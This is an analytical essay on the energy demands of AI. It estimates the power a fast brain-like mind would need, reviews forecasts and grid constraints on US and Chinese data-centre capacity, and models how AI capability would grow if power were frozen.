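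The figures in the table are for chips running at their advertised rate, and they leave out all other power use. In Meta's training run for Llama 3.1, the chips ran at about a third of that rate, and the rest of the site used roughly 70% as much power as the chips did. With both included, the figures for H100s are about five times as high.

It also assumes that the machine can work this fast in series, which a million H100s certainly cannot. If the brain takes about a hundred steps per second, each depending on the last, a machine a million times faster has 10 nanoseconds per step. That is 18 H100 clock cycles, too short even to fetch a number from the nearest on-chip memory. At a thousand times human speed, each step can take 10 microseconds, about as long as eight GPUs in one server need to combine their results. A thousandfold speed-up is therefore just beyond what GPUs can do now, and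 a millionfold speed-up would need a different kind of machine.

Moving data from memory to the processor adds a lot to the power needed. Cannell estimates that the brain stores about 1e15 bits in its synapses. Moving that many bits 3 cm, from a GPU's memory to its processor, takes about 3,000 joules. A machine running at human speed would do this a hundred times per second and draw 300 kW, over 400 times as much as the arithmetic. At a thousand times human speed, it would draw 300 MW. The brain avoids moving this data by storing each connection's strength at the synapse that uses it. Its long-distance signals only have to indicate which neurons fired, which Cannell estimates takes 10,000 times less energy than moving the connection strengths.

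A GPU could also save power by reading only the connections of active neurons, much as mixture-of-experts language models use only some of their weights for each token. According to Sandberg, the brain has enough energy for at most about 1% of its neurons to fire at once. Skipping the rest would cut the power needed from 300 kW to about 3 kW.

### An estimate from tokens

People speak at about 150 words per minute, or roughly 3 tokens per second. In February, an OpenAI employee announced that the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark was running at over 1,200 tokens per second, about 400 times the speed of speech (quoted in Willison, 2026).

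OpenAI hasn't published the model's energy per token, but we can estimate it from other systems. Luo and colleagues measured 17.5 joules per token on two graphics cards serving one request at a time, and eight B200s running TileRT use at most 16. At 17 joules per token, generating 1,200 tokens per second takes about 20 kW, or 50 W for each multiple of the speed of speech. A thousand times the speed of speech would take 50 kW, less than a tenth of the central estimate based on the brain's computation.

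The two estimates differ because a model does far less computation to produce a token than a person's brain does in the third of a second it takes to say it. At Erdil's 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP per token, a model writing 3 tokens per second does between 3e11 and 3e12 FLOP/s, which is 300 to 3,000 times less than Carlsmith's central value. Fetching the model's weights for a single user takes much more energy than the arithmetic, so the two estimates are closer than the FLOP counts suggest.

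A token is a poor unit of thought for other reasons too. While people talk, they also see, listen, keep their balance and plan what to say next, and a person may think for an hour before writing one sentence. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working where a person would see the answer at once. Some models don't write their tokens in sequence. Willison reports that Google's DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model, wrote 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds. It starts from a passage of blanks and fills in many of them in each pass, so the number of tokens doesn't show how many steps had to wait for the one before.

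Tokens from different models also differ in quality. Codex-Spark is a smaller relative of GPT-5.3-Codex, and when Willison asked both to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the slower GPT-5.3-Codex produced a much better drawing.

Comparing how long a person and a model take to do the same work avoids most of these problems. Suppose a problem takes a person an hour and a model 50,000 tokens. At 1,200 tokens per second, the model finishes in 42 seconds, which makes it 86 times as fast as the person, not 400 times. At 17 joules per token, it uses 236 Wh, twelve times as much as the person's brain uses in the hour. The same answer would use only 14 Wh, slightly less than the brain, if the model ran in a large batch at one joule per token, but it would take much longer.

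### An estimate from size

Signals cross the brain in about 10 milliseconds. In a machine that works like a brain but runs a million times faster, they have to cross in 10 nanoseconds. Light travels 3 metres in that time, so the machine can be no wider than that. If it used 20 W at human speed and its power rose in proportion to its speed, it would give off 20 MW of heat. Spread over the surface of a sphere 3 metres wide, this is about 70 W/cm², less than the heat flux of an H100 chip.

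The heat would have to leave from the inside as well, but that looks possible. Water flowing at one metre per second and warming by 20 °C could carry away 20 MW through channels with a total cross-section of about a quarter of a square metre, compared with 7 square metres for the whole sphere.

Less favourable assumptions make this much harder. If a signal has to cross the machine and return within the same 10 nanoseconds, the delay rule halves the width to 1.5 metres and the heat flux rises to 280 W/cm². The 10 milliseconds is also only a typical time, because nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second and the fastest cross the brain in little more than a millisecond. A machine that had to match the fastest fibres throughout could be only about 30 cm wide, with a heat flux of 7,000 W/cm². Its designers would do better to keep the parts that need fast connections next to each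 other.

Cannell concludes that a brain-sized machine running at 10 MW would be far hotter than the surface of the Sun. His calculation assumes that the machine cools only by radiating heat, but anyone building one would use coolant.

The estimate fails if the machine is only as efficient as an H100. It would then give off 0.7 GW, and the water channels would take up more than the sphere's cross-section. A million H100s also wouldn't fit in the sphere, since the air-cooled NVIDIA servers needed to hold them would form a stack 45 km high. A brain-like mind a million times faster than a person therefore needs a machine with roughly the brain's energy efficiency, and with memory and arithmetic in the same place. At a thousand times human speed, signals have 10 microseconds, in which they can travel up to 3 km, and a thousand H100s fit into one room.

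### What the speed is worth

A fast mind still has to wait for everything that doesn't speed up with it. If thinking takes a fraction p of a task's time and the mind becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs that only partly benefit from more processors.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Mind 10 times faster | 100 times | 1,000 times | Infinitely fast |
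|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Suppose a task takes a person 90 hours of thinking and 10 hours of waiting. A mind that thinks 100 times faster would finish it in 10.9 hours. Going from 100 to 1,000 times faster needs ten times the power and saves another 49 minutes. If the energy per thought stays the same, the thinking uses the same total electricity at either speed, but the faster machine thinks for only about five minutes of the ten hours. Its owner would want to give it other work while it waits.

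According to *Superintelligence 6*, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, objected to forecasts of explosive progress. He argued that even with faster thinking, slower processes would soon limit progress. In AI research, for example, Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 took 78 days of chip time. The run would not finish any sooner for a researcher who thought a thousand times faster than a person, and that researcher would experience it as 214 years.

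Yudkowsky and Soares accept the principle but dispute how much it limits a fast mind. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to their book, compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, and no vehicle can cut it below an hour. They reply that thinking can replace some experiments. A mind with centuries to consider each result could choose better experiments and learn more from them, so the waiting time would shrink as well. This is plausible where theory is strong and simulation takes little computation, but extra thinking helps much less where the answer depends on facts that nobody has measured.

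Sensing and acting on the physical world also get harder at high speed. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, points out that the faster a sensor takes readings, the less light or sound it receives for each one. A camera pixel that collects 10,000 photons in a hundredth of a second would collect, on average, one photon every hundred frames if it ran a million times faster. Motors and limbs respond slowly compared with a fast controller, and large ones respond more slowly than small ones.

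Sandberg adds that speed is often most valuable when it lets a system meet a deadline. An airbag's electronics must determine whether to inflate it within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash, which was possible by the early 1970s. Faster computers have since improved the decision, but there is little benefit in making it sooner. In financial markets, by contrast, traders race each other and the fastest may take the whole profit, so firms pay for more speed until the extra cost exceeds what it brings in.

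### One fast copy or many slow ones

Ignoring memory limits, 0.7 MW of H100s could run either one mind at a thousand times human speed or a thousand minds at human speed. Both options would take the same time to finish work that can be divided perfectly among the thousand minds. But if each step depends on the one before, the fast mind would finish in an hour what would take a human-speed mind about six weeks.

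*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, argues that on equal terms a fast mind is at least as good at everything as a group of slower minds. It can do the group's parallel jobs one after another and loses no time explaining its results to colleagues. The guide's one counterexample is that people in a group often have different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

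But one fast copy rarely needs the same power as several slow copies doing the same total work, and which needs less depends on the kind of mind. Copies of a language model can share each reading of the weights, but speeding up one copy loses this saving. In one SemiAnalysis test, making a copy ten times as fast meant running about 300 fewer slow ones.

The same would apply to identical copies of a brain-sized network on GPUs. A thousand copies running in step could share the 300 kW needed to read the connections, or 300 W each. With another 700 W for arithmetic, each copy would need about 1 kW, which is also Cannell's figure, and all thousand would need about 1 MW. One copy running at a thousand times the speed would have to read the connections a thousand times as often, so it would draw 300 MW to do the same amount of thinking as the thousand copies.

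Emulations with separate lives can't share in this way, because each has learned different things and so has different connections. An em that runs twice as fast needs twice the computing but hardly any more memory, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, while a second em needs its own memory. If the machine keeps its memory next to its arithmetic circuits, the faster em also uses no more energy per thought than a slower one, up to Hanson's top cheap speed.

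Even so, Hanson thinks most ems would typically run at about a thousand times human speed, not a million. Managers and programmers would run faster because their jobs involve coordinating many tasks. People notice a delay in conversation when it exceeds their reaction time, about a tenth of a second. For an em a thousand times faster, the limit is a ten-thousandth of a second, so it can talk comfortably with anyone within 15 km, which covers a city. At a million times human speed, the distance is 15 metres.

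## Can electricity supply keep up with AI's growth?

Running millions of copies of a model, or training a much larger one, takes far more power than running one fast mind. A company has to get that power from the grid or build its own supply. By 2024, forecasters were asking whether there would be enough, and some of their answers can now be checked against the data centres companies have built since.

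### Forecasts for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run developers could power by 2030. If training computation kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would take 2e29 FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need 5,000 ÷ 24, or about 200, times as much power as Llama's. Epoch estimated that Llama's whole training site drew 27 MW at its peak, which puts the 2030 run at about 6 GW.

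Epoch separately estimated that one site could get 1 to 5 GW of power, and that a developer could get more by training a model at many sites at once. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other computing would need 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have 8 GW. The estimate ranged from 2 to 45 GW, because a small change in the growth rate of total capacity or of other computing makes a large difference to what is left for AI. Epoch compared power with three other possible limits (chips, training data and signal delay) and expected power to be the first one reached, but still judged a run of 2e29 FLOP feasible.

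Two forecasts from 2025 extrapolate demand without accounting for supply. One used a dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers, in which the power use of the leading machines had doubled every year. If that trend continued, the leading machine of 2030 would draw 9 GW. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch concluded that companies could probably get the chips and the money but might run short of power.

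The other is *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the white paper EPRI wrote with Epoch. It assumes that each year training computation grows 4.2-fold, efficiency improves by 33 to 52%, and runs get 10 to 20% longer. The power needed for the largest run would then grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from about 100 MW in early 2025 to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. It warns that the three factors affect each other. For example, a company short of power might use more efficient chips to do more computation, so its power draw wouldn't fall.

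Forecasts for the whole AI industry vary as widely. EPRI expected AI capacity in the United States to rise from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030. Anthropic expected the country to need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028, but its document urged the government to speed up energy projects, so it had a reason to choose a high number. Ostrovsky (2026) says in Epoch's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* that US demand for AI could reach 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

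The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* gives a more cautious forecast. According to Tom's Hardware, the agency puts the current capacity of the world's data centres at 120 GW and expects another 120 GW by 2030, three quarters of it for AI.

| Forecast | Made in | What it covers | Power by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | One site | 1 to 5 GW |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | One training run over many US sites | 2 to 45 GW |
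| Supercomputer dataset | 2025 | Leading machine | 9 GW |
| EPRI | 2025 | Largest training run | 4 to 16 GW |
| EPRI | 2025 | All AI in the United States | over 50 GW |
| Ostrovsky | 2026 | All AI in the United States | up to 100 GW |
| IEA, via Tom's Hardware | 2026 | New AI capacity worldwide | about 90 GW |

The most ambitious targets come from the companies' leaders. Sam Altman has said he hopes OpenAI will have 250 GW by 2033, and Elon Musk has a goal of 1,000 GW with no date. The Information called both unlikely without a quick breakthrough in nuclear fusion or in putting AI servers in space.

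### What companies have built since 2024

Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle reached the low end of Epoch's 2024 range for a single site's power about four years early. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, one site would reach 9 GW in mid-2029.

Such a site would need more power than the largest US power station can produce, which is about 7 GW. Developers could avoid this problem by training one model at several sites. EPRI reports that companies have already built training clusters spread over 15 to 50 miles, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch thinks developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first. EPRI suggests that developers still prefer large sites partly because they may not yet have used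 up the places with good grid connections. If so, later sites will be harder to power.

Data centres have been built quickly where power was available. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less to build. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 and about 0.8 GW by November.

The industry as a whole also grew faster than Epoch AI had expected. Epoch counted about 30 GW of AI capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, as much as it had once forecast for the United States in 2030. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If the same share applies to power, the country had about 22 GW. That is over four times EPRI's estimate from August 2025. A few months of growth can't explain so large a gap, so the two counts must differ in what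 they include. Even so, Epoch's 2024 supply forecast, which it described as conservative, now looks too low.

Generating enough electricity for the world's data centres shouldn't be difficult in itself. The IEA expects their use to reach 1,000 TWh in 2030, about 515 TWh more than in 2025. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the agency expects total world demand to grow by 5,400 TWh over the same period, so data centres account for less than a tenth of the increase. But they cluster in a few places. Asianet Newsable reports that in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, demand from planned data centres would far exceed the peak that local grids can support. The IEA doesn't expect companies to build all of them.

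### Waiting for a grid connection

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but can't get it to them. Before connecting a power station or a large customer, the grid operator simulates the grid at peak demand. If the new connection would overload a line or a transformer, the utility has to upgrade that equipment first. The median wait for power stations rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. Data centres wait in a separate queue that works similarly.

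The queues are long partly because joining them is cheap and operators serve them in order of arrival. Developers request connections before they have customers, or request them in several places for the same project to see which is cheapest. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests they made since 2000. When a project drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for are removed from the plan, and the operator may have to restudy the projects behind it. In one extreme case, a 242 MW wind farm was already running when a new study raised its bill for grid upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million.

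The size of a queue is therefore a poor measure of demand. Data centres seeking to connect to the main Texas grid in October 2025 added up to 143.5 GW, though the grid's record peak for all customers was 85.9 GW. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America* cites 2,600 GW in the national queue, about twice the capacity of all US power stations combined. Most of that will never be built, and Stonepeak invests in infrastructure and wants faster permits. The paper also reports that Google has warned of delays of up to 12 years, which is more worrying because Google presumably intends to build its projects.

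Some shortages would remain even without the phantom projects. The Texas grid operator forecasts that it won't be able to meet demand in the summer of 2028, and in 2025 PJM, the largest US grid, couldn't buy enough future generating capacity to cover its projected demand. S&P Global adds that a data centre may be unable to use spare generation in its region if the lines between them are full. A renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, and transmission work can take three to five times as long, according to the IEA, as reported by Tom's Hardware. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, describes "a severe near-term supply crunch" and proposes new federal policies to relieve it.

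The most quoted figures on this side of the debate come from the insurance broker Howden, which found that power to US data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2% (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). These percentages apply to very different amounts, because data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, or roughly 60 GW out of 1,200. Growth of 19% would add 11 GW in a year, less than half of the 24 GW that the grid would add at 2%. At these rates, data centres would not need all of the grid's growth until around 2030, when their share would reach about 10%. However, other customers' demand is also rising, and much of the new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night.

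Howden also calculated that if data centres kept to 5% of the grid until 2030, they would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from elsewhere. This implies a total of 190 GW in the United States alone, compared with the 240 GW the IEA expects worldwide. Howden thinks the 110 GW figure is unlikely. Insurers earn money from nervous developers, but they also see many projects. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50 to 60% of data centre projects to miss the one- to two-year schedules developers are counting on.

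### The cost of electricity and the cost of waiting

In December 2025 four researchers at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky gives the main economic reason, which is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity an H100 uses in five years costs about $3,000, only about a tenth as much as the chip. Including its share of the servers, network and cooling raises the power from 700 W to about 1.2 kW and the electricity cost to $5,300, but the operator also has to buy that equipment. Electricity is a similar share of the cost of a whole site. Forethought put the five-year cost of a 1 GW data centre on the grid at $37.6 billion, and using a gigawatt continuously for five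 years costs $4.4 billion. If the price of electricity tripled, the site would cost about 23% more.

Waiting for power can cost much more than the power itself. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour brings in $17,500 a year, over three times its five-year electricity bill. A company that knows its power will be late can delay buying the chips and lose only the profit. But once the chip is running, its operator could pay up to $1.67 per kilowatt-hour, nearly 17 times the usual price, before the electricity cost as much as the rent brought in. This is why developers accept generators that a utility would consider too expensive.

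The comparison looks less favourable when a company has to build the supply itself. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the infrastructure to power the chips of a large training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, and that expanding the supply would take three to five years. The cost of solar power is of the same order. A site where panels produce a fifth of their rated power on average needs 5 kW of panels for each kilowatt it uses, plus perhaps 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries to get through the night. At $1 per watt for the panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for the batteries, that comes to $8,600 per kilowatt, or around $10,000 for each H100. A 1 GW site would need about 25 square kilometres of panels and would still run short of power in a cloudy week.

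More money also doesn't immediately increase the supply of equipment. A rich AI company can outbid other customers for a gas turbine, but the industry as a whole can't get more turbines until the factories that make them expand.

### Power plants at the data centre

Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, showed how quickly a developer can get power without waiting for the grid. When its first Colossus site in Memphis opened in 2024, it could draw only 8 MW from the grid, according to Works in Progress. The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines and planned to keep them as a backup once the utility had upgraded its lines. Ostrovsky says xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days.

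Many others are trying to do the same. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centres are considering off-grid power, and the University of Houston finds that utilities increasingly require large cloud companies to bring their own supply before they can connect to the grid. Tom's Hardware reports that about 180 GW of on-site power is planned or under construction in the United States. That is more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to add by 2030, so developers will presumably leave much of it unbuilt. Turbines are also in short supply. Some companies have installed converted jet engines, but manufacturers can't make enough turbine blades.

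404 Media objects that a warehouse full of GPUs is easy to build, while power stations and lines take years and cost billions more. This is generally true of large plants. Colossus got its power quickly by using many small turbines, but these are less efficient than a large gas plant, and other developers now want them too. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that favours gas, estimates that meeting the new demand by 2030 would take 10 to 20% more US gas production. It describes this as technically possible, with regulations and institutions as the main obstacles. New terminals for exporting liquefied gas will need about the same amount on top of that over the same period.

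An AI site's load also swings too suddenly for on-site gas turbines to follow, though batteries can. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* calls on-site batteries a critical technology for the next generation of AI data centres, and says that with the right incentives they could make the sites useful to the grid.

### Using less power at the peak

Utilities build a grid for the few hours each year when demand is highest, so much of it stands idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024. A data centre that could cut its demand during the hours of highest demand could connect without waiting for new lines and plants.

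Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid would have 76 GW of spare capacity if data centres gave up 0.25% of their annual energy by partly shutting down at peak times. That is equivalent to 22 hours of full shutdown a year, or 44 hours at half power. For an H100 at $2 an hour, 22 hours of lost rent comes to $44. Batteries or generators could keep the chips running for some of those hours.

Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. A training run uses thousands of chips working in step, so an operator can't simply switch off a third of them. The rules are another obstacle. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* criticises planners for assuming that every device on a site draws full power at once, and for requiring upgrades on that basis. Grids can pay power stations to produce less when there is too much electricity, but they have no comparable way to reward large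 customers for using less when there is too little.

The 76 GW figure therefore shows that the United States is short of power mainly when demand peaks, but it is weaker evidence of how much power developers will get. It depends on data centres giving up 22 hours' worth of power at the right times and in the right places, and it doesn't help a data centre whose local line is too small.

### Bills, air and votes

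Developers may find it harder to win over local opponents with money than to win over a utility. Arshad reports that US voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. In a survey that summer by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. Developers who lose a vote can look elsewhere, but such widespread opposition will leave them fewer places with both a good grid connection and a willing council.

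Many opponents of data centres blame them for higher electricity bills, and the evidence is mixed. Fortune (2025) attributed to data centres an increase of at least $15 a month in a typical Ohio household's bill. The IEA finds no clear relationship yet between growth in data centres and electricity prices, and Ostrovsky cites a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which US states with growing demand tended to have lower average prices. A utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, but everyone's bill may rise if it has to build new capacity.

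Newer and more local figures look worse for the industry. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. In the four grids they studied, data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused. Wholesale power makes up 30 to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6 to 10% if the supplier passed it on in full. In PJM's region, an independent monitor found that data centres caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in early 2026. Some analysts instead blame PJM's poor demand forecasts, and point out that prices rose much less in Texas.

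On-site generation avoids some of these costs but pollutes the air nearby. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near Colossus after xAI installed its turbines, reportedly without pollution controls. Companies that build their own gas plants faster are likely to have more disputes over air pollution.

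### The United States, China and other countries

China has much less trouble supplying electricity. David Fishman, an expert on the Chinese power industry, told Fortune that electricity isn't even a question there. China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar, which on average produce well below their rated power, made up 83% of this, but another 54 GW was coal and gas.

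The IEA expects China's annual electricity use to grow by about 2,600 TWh by 2030. The average yearly increase, 520 TWh, is more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. The newsletter ruima calculates that China has added at least twenty times the power its AI industry is expected to need over five years.

Yet China has far less AI computing than the US. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the US advantage at about ten times and attributes it to NVIDIA's lead in chips and the export controls that keep the best ones out of China. In 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

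China has plenty of power but few good chips, and has therefore fallen well behind the United States, which has plenty of chips but a congested grid. Chips have mattered more than power so far, but this could change if China learns to make better ones, since it could then power them faster than the United States could. It could also make up for some of their inefficiency by using more electricity.

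Europe has neither advantage. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than New Carlisle. Gulf states offer energy and capital, but Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt investment there.

### Power compared with other shortages

Leaders of AI companies often say electricity is their main constraint. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has said that power will limit every future data centre, which is also a reason to replace old chips with NVIDIA's more efficient ones. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has a more direct interest in identifying the constraint correctly. According to ruima, he and others say that the real shortage is of electricity and of data centres already connected to it, and that companies have more GPUs on order than they can plug in.

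The IEA lists power equipment alongside advanced chip packaging and memory chips as bottlenecks that it expects to last for several years, and it has lowered its forecast of electricity use because of them. If chip makers can't get enough memory, they will ship fewer chips and the industry will need less power. Reports of power shortages and chip shortages can both be true, because one company may have chips waiting for a grid connection in Virginia while another has power but no chips.

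A shortage of capital could also limit AI's growth. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026. In June, Epoch found that spending by five of them was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow more or draw on reserves. In August, it concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That could change if investors lost confidence, which could happen much faster than any change in the grid.

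### A delay, a slower rise or a ceiling

A late grid connection delays a data centre by a year or two, sometimes more, but the site then draws the power its owner planned. If AI capacity would otherwise double every year, delaying every project by two years leaves the industry with a quarter of the capacity it would have had at any given date, though the industry still reaches each level of capacity two years later. If capacity would otherwise grow by a third a year, the same delay leaves the industry with about 56%.

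A shortage of turbines, transformers and lines can also slow AI's growth, and some slowing is almost certain. If AI data centres' capacity doubled every year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would reach 960 GW at the end of 2030. Running at full power for a year, data centres with that capacity would use a quarter of the electricity that the IEA expects the world to consume in 2030. The IEA forecasts about 90 GW of new AI capacity over the five years. Added to Epoch's 30 GW, that implies fourfold growth, or 32% a year. Efficiency gains would let computing capacity grow faster than that, but it would be hard to keep training runs growing fourfold every year unless developers gave them a rising share of the total.

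CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* argues that power could put a ceiling on American innovation. A ceiling would be an amount of power that AI companies couldn't exceed however long they waited or however much they paid. The evidence so far supports one only if the United States keeps its present rules for connections and permits and its communities keep refusing sites. The US grid could take more load outside peak hours, gas companies could produce more fuel, and China already connects more generating capacity in a year than US data centres would need in 2030, even under Howden's extrapolation. It could be several years before American companies built on that scale, and meanwhile they would have to get more out of the power they had.

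## If power stopped growing, would AI capabilities stop growing too?

AI companies that could get no more power would still replace their chips with more efficient ones and find better ways to train models, so capabilities would keep growing, but more slowly. How much more slowly depends mostly on how quickly algorithms improve, and on whether that pace would continue if researchers had less new computation for experiments.

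### What effective compute is made of

The computation in a training run is its power, times the FLOP its chips do per joule, times its length in seconds. Better algorithms and better training data reduce the computation that a model needs to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* multiplies the computation by this saving to get the effective compute:

effective compute = power × energy efficiency × length of run × algorithmic efficiency

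If a new method cuts the computation needed to a third, a training run of the same size has three times the effective compute. By convention, effective compute also includes improvements in data.

| Factor | Recent growth per year | If power stopped growing |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the largest runs | 2 to 2.2 times | None |
| Energy efficiency of chips | 1.34 to 1.4 times | Would continue |
| Length of runs | 1.26 to 1.5 times | Little room left |
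| Algorithms and data | About 3 to 10 times | Disputed |

The estimate of 40% a year may be too high for the newest chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers chips up to the H100's generation. The best chip of 2026 does about twice as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100 did in 2022, a gain of about 20% a year. With the switch from 16-bit numbers on the H100 to 4-bit numbers on Rubin, the gain is about 80% a year, but developers can make that switch only once.

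Capability grows roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. The models' scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. To compare AI progress with and without a freeze on power, we should therefore compare the logarithms of effective compute rather than its raw multiples.

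### How fast do algorithms improve?

The usual estimate, that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy fell about threefold each year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, for models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 64 times a year on updated data.

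Ho, Denain and colleagues used their capability scale to estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying computation by about 6 each year. They began with Meta's Llama models, because each Llama family has models of several sizes trained in the same way, so comparing them shows how much capability extra computation adds. On average, multiplying the computation by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. After subtracting this effect from the progress of leading models, they found 0.297 points a year left over, which they attribute to algorithms. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of family, since Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20.

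The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. It tracked the least training computation that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach a given score. The median rate over all scores was 16 times a year, and a weighted average gave 60.

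The catch-up rate measures how quickly followers can use less computation to reach a level that someone else has already reached. A follower can use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training computation. But distillation only works after someone has trained the larger model, so the catch-up rate is a poor guide to how fast the best model would improve if power stopped growing.

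Other estimates fall in between. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about 4 a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, when it includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a much lower rate by experiment. They trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year.

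### A site held at 1 GW for five years

Suppose a company has a 1 GW site that it can never expand, but always fills it with the newest chips. If chips become 1.34 times as efficient each year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the company's effective compute is multiplied by 1.34 × 3, or about 4, each year. After five years it has about 1,000 times as much as it started with.

If training computation instead grew fivefold a year, at the top of the recent range, effective compute would grow by 5 × 3, or 15 times a year, and about 760,000-fold over five years. The frozen site would fall behind by a factor of more than 700, but on a logarithmic scale it would progress at 51% of the normal pace. In five years, it would make about two and a half years of normal progress.

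The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithms, per year | Five years at fixed power | Five years with fivefold yearly growth in computation | Pace at fixed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 4 times | 3,100 times | 18% |
| 1.57 times | 41 times | 30,000 times | 36% |
| 3 times | 1,000 times | 760,000 times | 51% |
| 6 times | 34,000 times | 24 million times | 61% |
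| 16 times | 4.5 million times | 3.3 billion times | 70% |
| 60 times | 3.4 billion times | 2.4 trillion times | 77% |

The totals differ enormously, but the relative pace rises only from 51% to 70% as the rate goes from 3 to 16 times a year. The last two rows use the catch-up rates, so they are not forecasts for the best models.

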